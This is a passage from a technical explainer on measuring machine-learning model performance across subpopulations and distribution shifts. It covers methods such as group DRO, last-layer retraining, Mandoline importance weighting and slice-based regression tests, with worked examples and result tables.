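where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and multiplies it at every step by $\exp(\eta \ell_g)$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model on the weighted loss. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.6 and 0.2 and a large step of $\eta = 1$, the new weights would be about 0.6 and 0.4.

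If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, all groups have a loss near zero, so the weights group DRO gives them make little difference. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with stronger limits on how closely the network could fit the training data.

Group balancing is simpler. One version discards examples until all groups are the same size. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups has 1,521 examples, so this would leave only about 4% of the data. The other version keeps all the data but gives examples from small groups more weight. On MultiNLI, one example from the smallest group would count as much as 44 from the largest.

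In last-layer retraining, developers train the network as usual, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a small balanced dataset. This can work because a network that relies on backgrounds to classify birds has often learned to recognize the birds too, so the last layer only needs to weight the two kinds of information differently. Retraining one layer also takes little compute.

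*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson et al., 2025) compares these methods with the method it introduces, which also replaces the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy when group labels are available for at least some of the data.

| | Birds on backgrounds | Celebrity faces | Online comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.9% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 66.5% |
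| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Balancing by weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Diverse prototypes | 94.1% | 90.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

All the methods help a lot on birds and faces, but none helps much on online comments. The table combines results from different papers, which makes the ranking less reliable. On the birds, Jain and colleagues report only 72.5% for group DRO and 57.9% for standard training. Differences in training setup can matter as much as the choice of method, so a developer should compare several methods on the same data.

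Jain and colleagues' own method estimates how each training example affects performance on every group, gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and removes only the examples whose overall effect is negative. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 87.2% on the birds and from 67.2% to 76.0% on MultiNLI. The method needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training data. However, the estimates came from 100 models, each trained on half the data, which would take a great deal of compute for a large model.

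### Which weaknesses retraining can fix

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They also tested balancing the data separately for the last layer and for the rest of the network, which produces the features the last layer uses. The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training.

| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute missing from training |
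|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data for the features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Balanced data for the last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

If A's errors on negation come from a spurious correlation, retraining the last layer is a good first attempt. If negation is rare in the training data (attribute imbalance), the features themselves may need improving. When an attribute was missing from the training data, neither kind of balancing helped, so the obvious response is to collect examples that have it.

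The zero for attribute imbalance probably understates the possible improvement. In the main experiments, the methods had no group labels, so they balanced the classes instead. Balancing classes can't correct for an attribute that is equally rare in every class. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached only 64.1% in this setting, slightly below standard training, but the table above lists 77.7% for group DRO with group labels. Labeling the groups may be more worthwhile than trying another training method.

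Developers can still choose well between versions of a model without group labels. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training against an ideal rule that used the true worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the ideal rule's on average. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked reduced the gap to 1.8 points and needed only the ordinary labels.

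### What a higher minimum can cost

A higher worst-group accuracy can come with more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and the two groups are patients with and without it.

| | Cases found | False alarms | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 25 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 50% | 57% |
| Eager model | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 80% | 17% |

The eager model has much higher worst-group accuracy, but its precision is much lower because five out of six of its alarms are false. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in several real datasets, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what follows an alarm. A second look by a radiologist is a small burden compared with a missed pneumothorax, but unnecessary surgery could seriously harm the patient.

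### Tables of data

For data in tables, such as income or medical records, developers should try a good ordinary model before any of these methods. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model, in more than 340,000 configurations, on eight such datasets with four groups each. Tree-based models such as XGBoost, which were trained only for average performance, matched or beat methods designed for robustness or fairness. In the two cases where another method had higher worst-group accuracy, the difference was within the margin of error.

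The trees also took less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 configurations of XGBoost took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 training runs of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

The robust methods did even worse when Gardner and colleagues picked the versions with the lowest loss on the worst-predicted fraction of examples. Some of these versions had much lower worst-group accuracy than those picked for average accuracy. The tree-based models did well by either criterion.

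The robust methods all used simple neural networks, which often do poorly on tabular data, so the study can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the model type. Its results are still a good reason to start with tree-based models on tabular data, but they have little bearing on text or images.

### Diverse prototypes

To and colleagues designed their method mainly for cases where nobody has labeled the groups. It freezes a trained network and replaces the last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has a prototype for every class, which is a typical point in the space of the network's features. The closer an input $x$ lies to a class's prototype, the more probable that class is:

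$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-D(f(x), p_y))}{\sum_k \exp(-D(f(x), p_k))} .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's representation of the input, $p_y$ is the prototype for class $y$, and $D$ is a distance. Each classifier trains on a different sample with equal numbers of examples from each class, and a penalty discourages prototypes that resemble earlier ones for the same class. For waterbirds, one prototype might end up near birds in water and another near birds on land. The final prediction averages the probabilities from the 15 classifiers.

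Without group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 94.1% on birds, from 66.5% to 84.6% on faces, and from 66.5% to 70.9% on MultiNLI. It fell slightly on online comments, from 69.4% to 68.9%.

Most of the improvement probably comes from replacing the last layer and training it on fresh, balanced data, as in last-layer retraining, rather than from diversity. In a test on four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by only about 3 points, a relative gain of 3.7%. The full method's average gain over standard training on the same datasets was about 11 points.

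Yang and colleagues found no progress on attributes missing from training, but To and colleagues report progress there too. On NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.3% to 50.0%. Each figure was the same in every run, which suggests that the worst group contains only a few photographs. A rise from 53.3% to 63.0% on Living17, another image collection, is more convincing.

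### Slices as regression tests

In software development, regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change, such as a fix for a weak slice. A regression test on slices fails if the score on any slice falls below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

Muse and colleagues used CASPER, their program for grouping software-repair tasks, to divide 500 problems from a public benchmark into slices. They then changed either the language model that fixes the problems or the instructions in its prompt, and counted the slices where failures increased.

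| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting a fix | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for running commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

A fifth of the slices got worse even when the overall score rose by nearly 25 points. More than half got worse after the third change, even though it mainly reworded the instructions on when and how to submit a finished fix.

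These counts probably overstate the damage, because the slices contain only 5 to 19 problems and a single extra failure counts as a regression. CASPER also builds slices on which the old version nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and a slice with only successes can't improve. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of solving each of five problems and solves them all. If nothing changes, it still has a 23% chance of failing at least one on the next run. Muse and colleagues used settings that reduce such randomness, but running the old version twice would show how much randomness remains.

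To save time, CASPER runs the new version on one to four problems from each slice. It uses the results and the system's activity logs to predict which slices got worse, then ranks them so developers can check the most likely ones first. With 52 slices, this takes 52 to 208 runs instead of 500.

Muse and colleagues measured how quickly CASPER's ranking led to the slices that had actually got worse. It beat a random order by 8% to 49%, depending on the change and the number of problems per slice. But random order is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a simple ranking by the number of new failures in the sample would be more informative.

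Running the company's whole test set of reviews takes little compute, so the company can check every named slice after each change. Replacing model A with model B would lower accuracy on reviews without negation from 95% to 92%. If the company forbade any drop, it would have to reject B despite its ten-point gain on reviews with negation. It would be better to set a minimum score for each slice and have someone examine any large drop that leaves the score above that minimum. If the company retrains a model on new reviews with negation, it should keep those reviews out of the test slice, or the score will partly measure how well the model remembers them.

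## Estimating performance when the mix of subpopulations changes

If only the proportions of subpopulations change, a model's slice scores and the new proportions are enough to predict its new average accuracy. The company with the customer reviews can weight each model's old accuracy on each slice by that slice's new proportion. Suppose the share of reviews with negation rises from 20% to 50%. Model A's accuracy falls from 91% to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85%, while B's falls only from 90.6% to 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 85 = 88.5%.

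### The reweighting calculation

If a fraction $q$ of the reviews contain negation, A's accuracy in percent is $95 - 20q$ and B's is $92 - 7q$. The two are equal at $q = 3/13$, or about 23%, so a small rise in negation would eliminate A's lead. If B's ten-point lead on reviews with negation has a margin of error of 4.3 points, as in the earlier comparison, the two could be equal at any share from 17% to 34%.

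The calculation assumes that inputs and labels have the same distribution within each slice as before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x, y \mid k) = P_{\text{old}}(x, y \mid k) \quad \text{for every slice } k .$$

The estimate requires the model's accuracy within each slice to stay the same, which the company can check only by labeling some new reviews. Accuracy on reviews with negation should stay the same if the new ones are similar to the old ones and include the same share of complaints. The slices must also cover all the data without overlapping. The company can get the new proportions without labels by running its negation rule on the new reviews and counting.

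A prediction for a very different mix is less precise because it relies more on the smaller slice. The margin of error is about 1.2 points for A's 91% and 2.2 points for its predicted 85% at a 50% share of negation. If only 20 of the 2,000 test reviews contained negation, the margin for that prediction would be 9.5 points.

The company can get the same answer by giving each old review a weight, which is its slice's new share divided by its old share. Reviews with negation get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so A's predicted accuracy is

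$$\frac{2.5 \times 300 + 0.625 \times 1{,}520}{2{,}000} = 0.85 .$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting, and pollsters do much the same when too few young people answer a survey. Unequal weights reduce the information in the sample, and the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures the loss. Here it is 1,280, so the 2,000 weighted reviews contain roughly as much information as 1,280 unweighted ones.

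### Mandoline

The weights are harder to work out when several slicing functions overlap and are sometimes wrong. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for this case. It requires labeled examples from the old data, unlabeled examples from the new data, and slicing functions that reflect what the user expects to change.

Slicing functions can leave out differences between the old and new data that don't affect the model's accuracy. The alternative is to weight each full text by an estimate of how much more common it has become, but this works badly for inputs as complicated as text and can fail because of an irrelevant detail. For example, if every old review mentions last year's catalog and every new one mentions this year's, no old review resembles the new data and all the weights are zero, even if the catalog has no effect on accuracy.

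Mandoline works as follows:

1. Run every slicing function on the old and new examples. Each function returns 1 if the example is in the slice, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if the function can't tell.
2. Use half of the old examples, together with the new ones, to estimate a weight for each combination of results.
3. Apply the weights to the other half of the old examples and take the weighted average of the model's right and wrong answers.

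If $g_i$ is the result for slice $i$, the weight is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \delta_i g_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \delta_{ij}\, g_i g_j\Big),$$

where $E$ is a list of pairs of slices that the user considers correlated. The program chooses the numbers $\delta$ that make the weighted old data as similar as possible to the new data. When the slicing functions make no mistakes, this means that each slice has the same share in both. With negation as the only slice, $\delta$ is about 0.69, which gives the weights 2.5 and 0.625 again.

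The terms for pairs account for correlated slices. If long reviews often contain negation, matching the share of long reviews and the share of reviews with negation separately could still leave too many or too few long reviews with negation. Mandoline pairs each function with at most one other, so ten functions need at most 15 numbers, whereas a separate weight for every combination would take 1,024. Fitting fewer numbers requires much less data, but this approach ignores any link between three slices.

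To handle mistakes in a slicing function, the user supplies a small table with the probability that an example belongs to the slice, given the function's result. If 5% of the reviews that the rule doesn't flag do contain negation (such as "hardly works"), each unflagged review gets 95% of the weight for reviews without negation plus 5% of the weight for reviews with it. The user has to estimate these probabilities, for example by checking a sample by hand.

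### How wrong the estimate can be

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the error that holds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$\text{error} \le \text{hidden shift} + \text{mistakes in the tables} + \hat M (c+1) \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\varepsilon)}{n}} .$$

The hidden shift is the change, within each combination of slices, in properties that affect accuracy but that no slicing function captures. The last term comes from chance. In it, $n$ is the number of labeled old examples, $\hat M$ is the largest weight and $c$ is a constant that depends on the old data. More data shrinks only this term. The term grows with the largest weight, which can be very large when a slice was rare in the old data. If negation rose from 1% to 50% of reviews, for example, the largest weight would be 50 instead of 2.5.

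The researchers tested Mandoline on several shifts. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The other methods compared the inputs without using slices.

| Shift | No adjustment | Best other method | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces, more of them blurred | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, different mix of identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
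| Natural language inference, from SNLI to MultiNLI | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the test on faces, the share of blurred photographs rose from 1% to 30%. The model was right on 97.5% of the sharp photographs and 91% of the blurred ones. The simple formula predicts 95.55%, and the true accuracy was 95.6%. This is mainly a check on the arithmetic, because the researchers produced the shift by changing only the proportions. The same is true of the test on comments, where another method did slightly better than Mandoline. The test on comments also shows that crude rules can be good enough. When keyword searches replaced the human labels for identity groups, the error was 0.10 points, no worse than before.

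The move from SNLI to MultiNLI is a more realistic test because MultiNLI contains many more kinds of text. Chen and colleagues sliced the data by the model's own behavior, using three functions for the answer it gave and six for how uncertain it was. Across eight models, Mandoline's largest error was 5.9 points, compared with at least 14.6 for the other methods. It also ranked the models correctly except for the best three, whose true accuracies were within a point of each other. Defining slices this way requires no knowledge of the data, but it assumes that a model is right equally often at a given level of uncertainty in the old and new data. An overconfident model could easily violate this assumption.

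The hardest test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first. In SNLI, the second sentence follows from the first in all but 1.7% of such pairs, while in HANS it follows in only half. The share of right answers within the slice therefore changed along with the slice's size. Even after the researchers moved 1% of HANS into the old data, the estimate based on a single slice for shared words was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and also adding the output of a classifier trained to tell old data from new reduced it to 0.6.

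The researchers could tell that the error was falling because they had the labels for HANS. A company without labels for its new reviews would get a different estimate each time it added a slice and wouldn't know which one to believe. If the estimate keeps changing as reasonable slices are added, the company should label some new reviews instead.

### Testing possible shifts with one dataset

A regulator may have to judge a model before anyone has data from the hospitals that will use it. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, describes a way to use the available data to look for shifts that would hurt the model's performance. Like worst-case subpopulation loss, the method considers the subpopulation of a given size on which the model performs worst, but the user can require some variables to keep their original distribution.

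Let $F$ be the variables that stay fixed, $C$ the ones that may change, and $\mu(C,F)$ the average loss for examples with those values. The worst loss for a subpopulation that makes up a share $s$ of the data is

$$R_s = \sup_h \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(C,F)\,\mu(C,F)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(C,F) \mid F\big] = s ,$$

where $h$, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of those examples that the subpopulation includes. The condition means that it must take the same fraction of every group defined by $F$.

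Suppose a model has these error rates on four sets of 500 reviews:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 30% | 20% |
| Books | 10% | 2% |

If the mix of products may change, the worst half of the data is all the kettle reviews, with an error rate of 25%. If the company knows that it will keep selling as many books as kettles and that only review length may change, the worst half must include both products equally. It is then the long reviews, with an error rate of 20%. Ruling out shifts that won't happen makes the estimate less pessimistic.

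Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in emergency patients. The model uses lab test results, and doctors order lab tests at different rates in different hospitals. The researchers kept the patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let the pattern of test orders change. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and for 23% in the worst 39% of the data. The rate at a second hospital with similar patients was also 23%, and the model's accuracy there was close to the estimate for the worst 39%.

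This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of hospitals. The researchers also needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which point on their curve to compare. Accuracy is also a weak measure for this task. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a program that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

The description of the worst cases may be the more useful result. As the worst subpopulation gets smaller, the link within it between having sepsis and getting the test gets weaker, so the model is likely to do worse in hospitals that test nearly everyone. A buyer can check how widely a hospital tests before installing the model. The method can't cover situations absent from the data. For example, the paper says it can't predict performance in intensive care from emergency-room data alone.

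If Li and colleagues are right that this estimator is not properly corrected for bias, the stated confidence intervals are no longer guaranteed to be valid. The problem is probably limited, though. When no variables are fixed, the two estimators differ only in that Li and colleagues choose the cutoff for the worst examples to minimize one term. With the same auxiliary model and the same selection of worst examples, the disputed estimate of the loss can therefore never be lower than theirs, so any difference makes it more conservative.

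### Predicting from average accuracy alone

Developers often know only a model's average accuracy, but two models with the same average can have very different accuracies when the mix of subpopulations changes. Suppose 10% of the old data come from a minority subpopulation. A model with 95% accuracy on the majority and 45% on the minority averages 90%, and so does a model with 91% and 81%. If the two subpopulations become equally common, the first model's average drops to 70%, while the second's drops only to 86%.

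Earlier research suggested that such cases are rare in practice. Studies including one by Miller and colleagues in 2021 plotted many models' accuracies on new data against their accuracies on old data and found that the points fell almost on a straight line after a probit transformation. This transformation converts each accuracy into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. The line can then be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old.

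In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested this for changes in the mix of subpopulations. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models, typically on a mix of 90% majority and 10% minority images, and tested them on equal numbers of both. Accuracy on the minority was closely related to accuracy on the majority, but the relationship was curved. The curve persisted across model types, training times and several training methods meant to cope with shifts, including group DRO.

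The result is surprising because a simple mixture of two of the models would behave differently. If a coin flip decided which of the two answered for each image, the mixture's accuracies would lie on the straight line between them. That line can therefore be reached, yet the trained models all lay well away from it.

Spurious correlations explain much of the bend. Three of the datasets had one, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and their curves stayed bent after the probit transformation. The transformation straightened the curves for the other three datasets, in agreement with the earlier studies. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the number of images in each class and each subpopulation constant and strengthened only the correlation between the two, which made the curve more bent.

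On part of such a curve, models that do better on the majority do worse on the minority. Suppose a new version of a model gains one point on the majority and loses three on the minority. Its average rises by 0.6 points on the old mix but falls by one point when the two groups are equally common. A developer who picks the version with the best average on the old mix would make the model less robust without noticing.

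The same problem affects a method that predicts accuracy from unlabeled data by measuring how often pairs of models agree. If all the models have learned to associate sofas with cats, they agree on wrong answers, and the method overestimates their accuracy. Liang and colleagues studied fairly small image datasets, so the exact curves may not carry over to language models. For a single model, anyone with separate scores for the majority and minority can still calculate the new average directly as a weighted sum, without a line or a curve.

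### Language models and real traffic

Public benchmarks for language models often have a very different mix of tasks from real use. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compares SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks for fixing real software, with 14,603 records of people using coding assistants. Debugging makes up 62.2% of SWE-bench but 14.2% of the real requests.

An evaluator could correct for the share of debugging tasks alone by giving them a weight of about 0.23 and the rest about 2.3. The mix of settings is harder to correct. Programming settings account for 98.6% of SWE-bench but 41.8% of the real requests, so each of the few tasks from other settings would need a weight of about 42. With these weights, 1,000 tasks would have an effective sample size of about 41. *Trace2Eval* instead selects new tasks to match the real requests, so 14.3% of its tasks are debugging and 42.0% are in programming settings.

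Reweighting cannot help with a category that the benchmark lacks. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) therefore recommends adding tasks of every type that is common among the intended users but rare or absent in the benchmark, and stating exactly which users, product and period the mix comes from. Its own mix comes from about 14,000 messages that a language model sorted into types. When several models labeled the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed 76.1% of the time on average, so the proportions are uncertain as well as the scores.

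Weighting every category equally is also a choice, and often a bad one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's abilities to a bridge with spans of two and eight meters. The average span is five meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 meters. In the same way, users may spend most of their time on the tasks where a model is weak. The argument is theoretical, and whether it holds for a given product depends on what its users ask.

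Some evaluators choose the weights by judgment. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 70% of the weight to two sets of math problems and the rest to science questions and a test of truthfulness, then recalculates the scores with other weights. Recalculating is worth copying because a ranking that depends on the exact weights is not very useful.

Changing the weights often leaves the ranking of models the same. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, under three sets of weights. The scores changed but the ranking didn't, and the best model led the next by 9.8 to 10.7 points. The weights were fairly similar, though, since the most unusual set only doubled the weight of 23 quantitative and scientific subjects relative to the others. No weights can reverse the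 order of two models if one is better on every slice, but models A and B are each better on one slice, which is why they change places.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates weights from the prompts instead of from named categories. It used scores on existing coding benchmarks to predict four CodeLlama models' scores on others, with an average error of 1.1 points for code correctness. Coding benchmarks probably resemble each other more than they resemble real requests, so the error on real traffic could be larger.

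Reweighting can also repair a test set. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used a program to rewrite prompts in different styles and dropped the rewrites that changed the meaning. Hard questions lost more rewrites than easy ones, so the researchers sorted the original prompts into ten levels of difficulty and restored each level's original share. Reweighting is safe here because the original proportions are known.

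With real traffic, the scores are usually a bigger worry than the proportions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports scores by occupation for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On business and finance questions, the model scored 82.9% on MMLU-Pro and 52.5% on SuperGPQA, two collections of exam-style questions. A company whose users mostly ask about business therefore doesn't know which score to use in the weighted sum, even if it has counted their requests carefully. Labeling the model's answers to 100 real requests would give a margin of error of at most about 10 points, small enough to tell 83% from 53%.

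## Distribution shifts that slicing the test set cannot show

Slicing only regroups examples already collected, so it can't show how a model will do on inputs unlike any of them. Suppose the share of reviews with negation rises from 20% to 50%, but these reviews are now sarcastic ("never had a kettle leak so beautifully") and model A gets only 60% of them right instead of 75%. Reweighting A's old slice scores still gives a predicted accuracy of 85%, while the actual accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%. The company couldn't detect the error from the calculation, because the negation rule still counts these reviews correctly.

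### Four changes that slice scores miss

The test set may lack a whole subpopulation. If the company starts selling in Germany, it will get reviews in German, and it has no slice or score for them. A rule that looks for "not" and "never" will put German complaints in the slice without negation, so the company would expect A to get 95% of them right. New subpopulations also emerge over time. Goel and colleagues give the example of a model that detects names in news articles and becomes outdated as new names appear.

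The inputs within a slice may also change, as with the sarcastic reviews. The company would notice this only by labeling some of the new reviews.

In other cases, the relation between input and label changes. The company might start counting reviews that praise a product but complain about its delivery as negative, after years of counting them as positive. The reviews haven't changed, but A's answers are now wrong. More often the right answer stays the same and some clue to it disappears. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they considered cancerous, but in real use the network would have to classify unmarked lesions.

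The clue's relationship to the label can even reverse. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) discusses an artificial example with colored digits, where the color usually agrees with the label in two sets of images and usually disagrees in a third. Standard training methods did well on the first two sets and badly on the third. Adding another set where color agreed with the label hardly helped, but adding one where it disagreed brought the worst score much closer to the typical one.

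Slicing can sometimes predict this kind of failure. If the old test set contains a few digits whose color disagrees with their label, an evaluator can score them separately and give that slice a much larger weight. This requires slicing by color and label together, since a slice of all red digits would mix those whose color agrees with their label and those whose color doesn't.

Finally, someone may choose inputs because the model gets them wrong. Model B's 85% accuracy on reviews with negation was measured on ordinary reviews. Suppose a customer wants a complaint to appear among the positive reviews, and each new wording has an independent 15% chance of being classified as positive. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 80%. A real attacker could do better by learning from each attempt.

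### Why worst-case subpopulation loss has the same limit

Worst-case subpopulation loss considers every subpopulation above a certain size, so it may seem to cover unexpected changes too. But Li and colleagues define these subpopulations as parts of the existing population, $P_Z = aQ_Z + (1-a)Q'_Z$ with $a \ge \alpha$. Since neither part can be negative, $a\,Q_Z(z)$ can't be larger than $P_Z(z)$. Therefore

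$$Q_Z(z) \le \frac{P_Z(z)}{a} \le \frac{P_Z(z)}{\alpha} .$$

In a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the original data, no kind of input can have more than $1/\alpha$ times its original share. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 20 times. If 0.1% of the original reviews were in German, German reviews could make up at most 2% of any subpopulation considered. If none were in German, their share would be zero however small $\alpha$ was.

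The measure also assumes that the average loss for each value of $Z$ stays the same. With negation as the only attribute, half of the worst 40% of the old reviews contain negation, and A's error rate on that 40% is 15%. This matches the 85% accuracy that reweighting predicted, but A's actual error rate on the new reviews is 22.5%. Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ can't raise the worst-case error above 25%, although A gets 40% of the sarcastic reviews wrong.

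More detailed attributes help only if the old data contain examples of the problem. If $Z$ included the full text and label of each review, the worst 9% would be the reviews A gets wrong, and the worst-case error would be 100%. No shift could produce a higher error, but B and almost any other model would also score 100%, so the figure wouldn't help in choosing between models.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

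D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three ways to test a model beyond its average accuracy. A stratified test is the same as slicing. A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from another camera. A contrastive test modifies individual inputs and checks whether each answer changes as it should.

Contrastive tests can reveal changes in a model's predictions that average accuracy does not show. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and again gets 80 right after someone rewrites the reviews without changing their meaning. If 15 right answers became wrong and 15 wrong ones became right, its predictions changed on 30 reviews while its accuracy stayed the same.

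D'Amour and colleagues used these tests to study underspecification, where a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same model several times, changing only details such as the random seed.

Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They compared the models' AUCs on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUCs varied more between models on the new camera type, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the increase (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. Slicing the ordinary test set by camera type would not have revealed these differences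 because that set had no images from the new type.

In another experiment, the researchers compared the accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers on different skin types. They shuffled the skin-type labels many times to test whether the models varied more on one skin type than chance would explain.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
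| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for type IV suggests a real difference, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory. It would not remain significant after a correction for four tests, since the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0125. The retinal experiment is therefore better evidence. The skin experiment was a stratified test, though, so if the difference is real, slicing the test set was enough to find it.

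The variation was much clearer in their experiments with ordinary photographs and text. Fifty image models averaged 75.9% accuracy on a standard test set, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. One hundred versions of BERT trained for natural language inference all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test set, but their ranking on that set poorly predicted their ranking on harder tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.17 for a test with added negation and 0.07 for HANS, the sentence pairs with shared words.

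These models are from 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiments are a good reason to repeat stress tests whenever developers retrain a model, even if its average accuracy hasn't changed.

### New hospitals and new breeds of dog

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues usually report the score on the worst domain for subpopulation shift, where only the proportions of the domains change, and the average score for domain generalization, where the domains are new. Some datasets combine both problems. For example, one tests models on satellite images from familiar regions but from years not covered by the training data.

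The table gives results for four of the ten datasets. The scores are accuracies except for the wildlife photographs, where they are F1 scores. The last column shows results for models trained with group DRO.

| | Before the shift | After the shift | After the shift, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
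| Online comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Product reviews, new users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |

For the comments dataset, the score "before the shift" is the average over all groups, so slicing the test set is enough to find the drop. The drop at the new hospital appears only on slides from that hospital. Group DRO helped on the comments but not on the other three datasets, so improving a model on its worst known group doesn't necessarily prepare it for new domains.

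A lower score on new data doesn't prove that the shift caused it, because the new cases may just be harder. In one dataset, models find heads of wheat in photographs, which is harder where the plants grow densely. Koh and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same new images. A model trained partly on images from the new regions scored 63.3%, while one trained only on the old regions scored 49.6%. Since both were tested on the same images, the 13.7-point difference can't be due to harder images. The company could find out whether A works on German reviews without this comparison, but the comparison would help it decide whether German training data would improve A.

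Some distribution shifts hardly lower performance. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of WILDS for this reason, including one where models judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews from different product categories and years.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests models on new subpopulations of familiar classes. For example, a model might learn the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. The paper groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes, such as "bear" or "fence", and randomly divides the categories in each class between training and testing. It calls this "subpopulation shift", although the subpopulations are new to the model rather than just more or less common.

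Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. To check that the task was reasonable, the researchers showed people images from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort images of the new subpopulations into those classes. People's accuracy dropped only slightly. On the same two-class tasks, the best model beat people on familiar subpopulations but did worse on new ones. Retraining its last layer on the new subpopulations recovered part of the loss, so the network had learned some useful features but combined them badly for the new images.

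The results from WILDS and BREEDS are now mainly of historical interest. Many current models are trained on far larger collections of images and text, which probably include many Dalmatians. The method is still useful because the new and old images come from the same collection, which rules out differences in how people gathered or labeled them.

### New data need slices too

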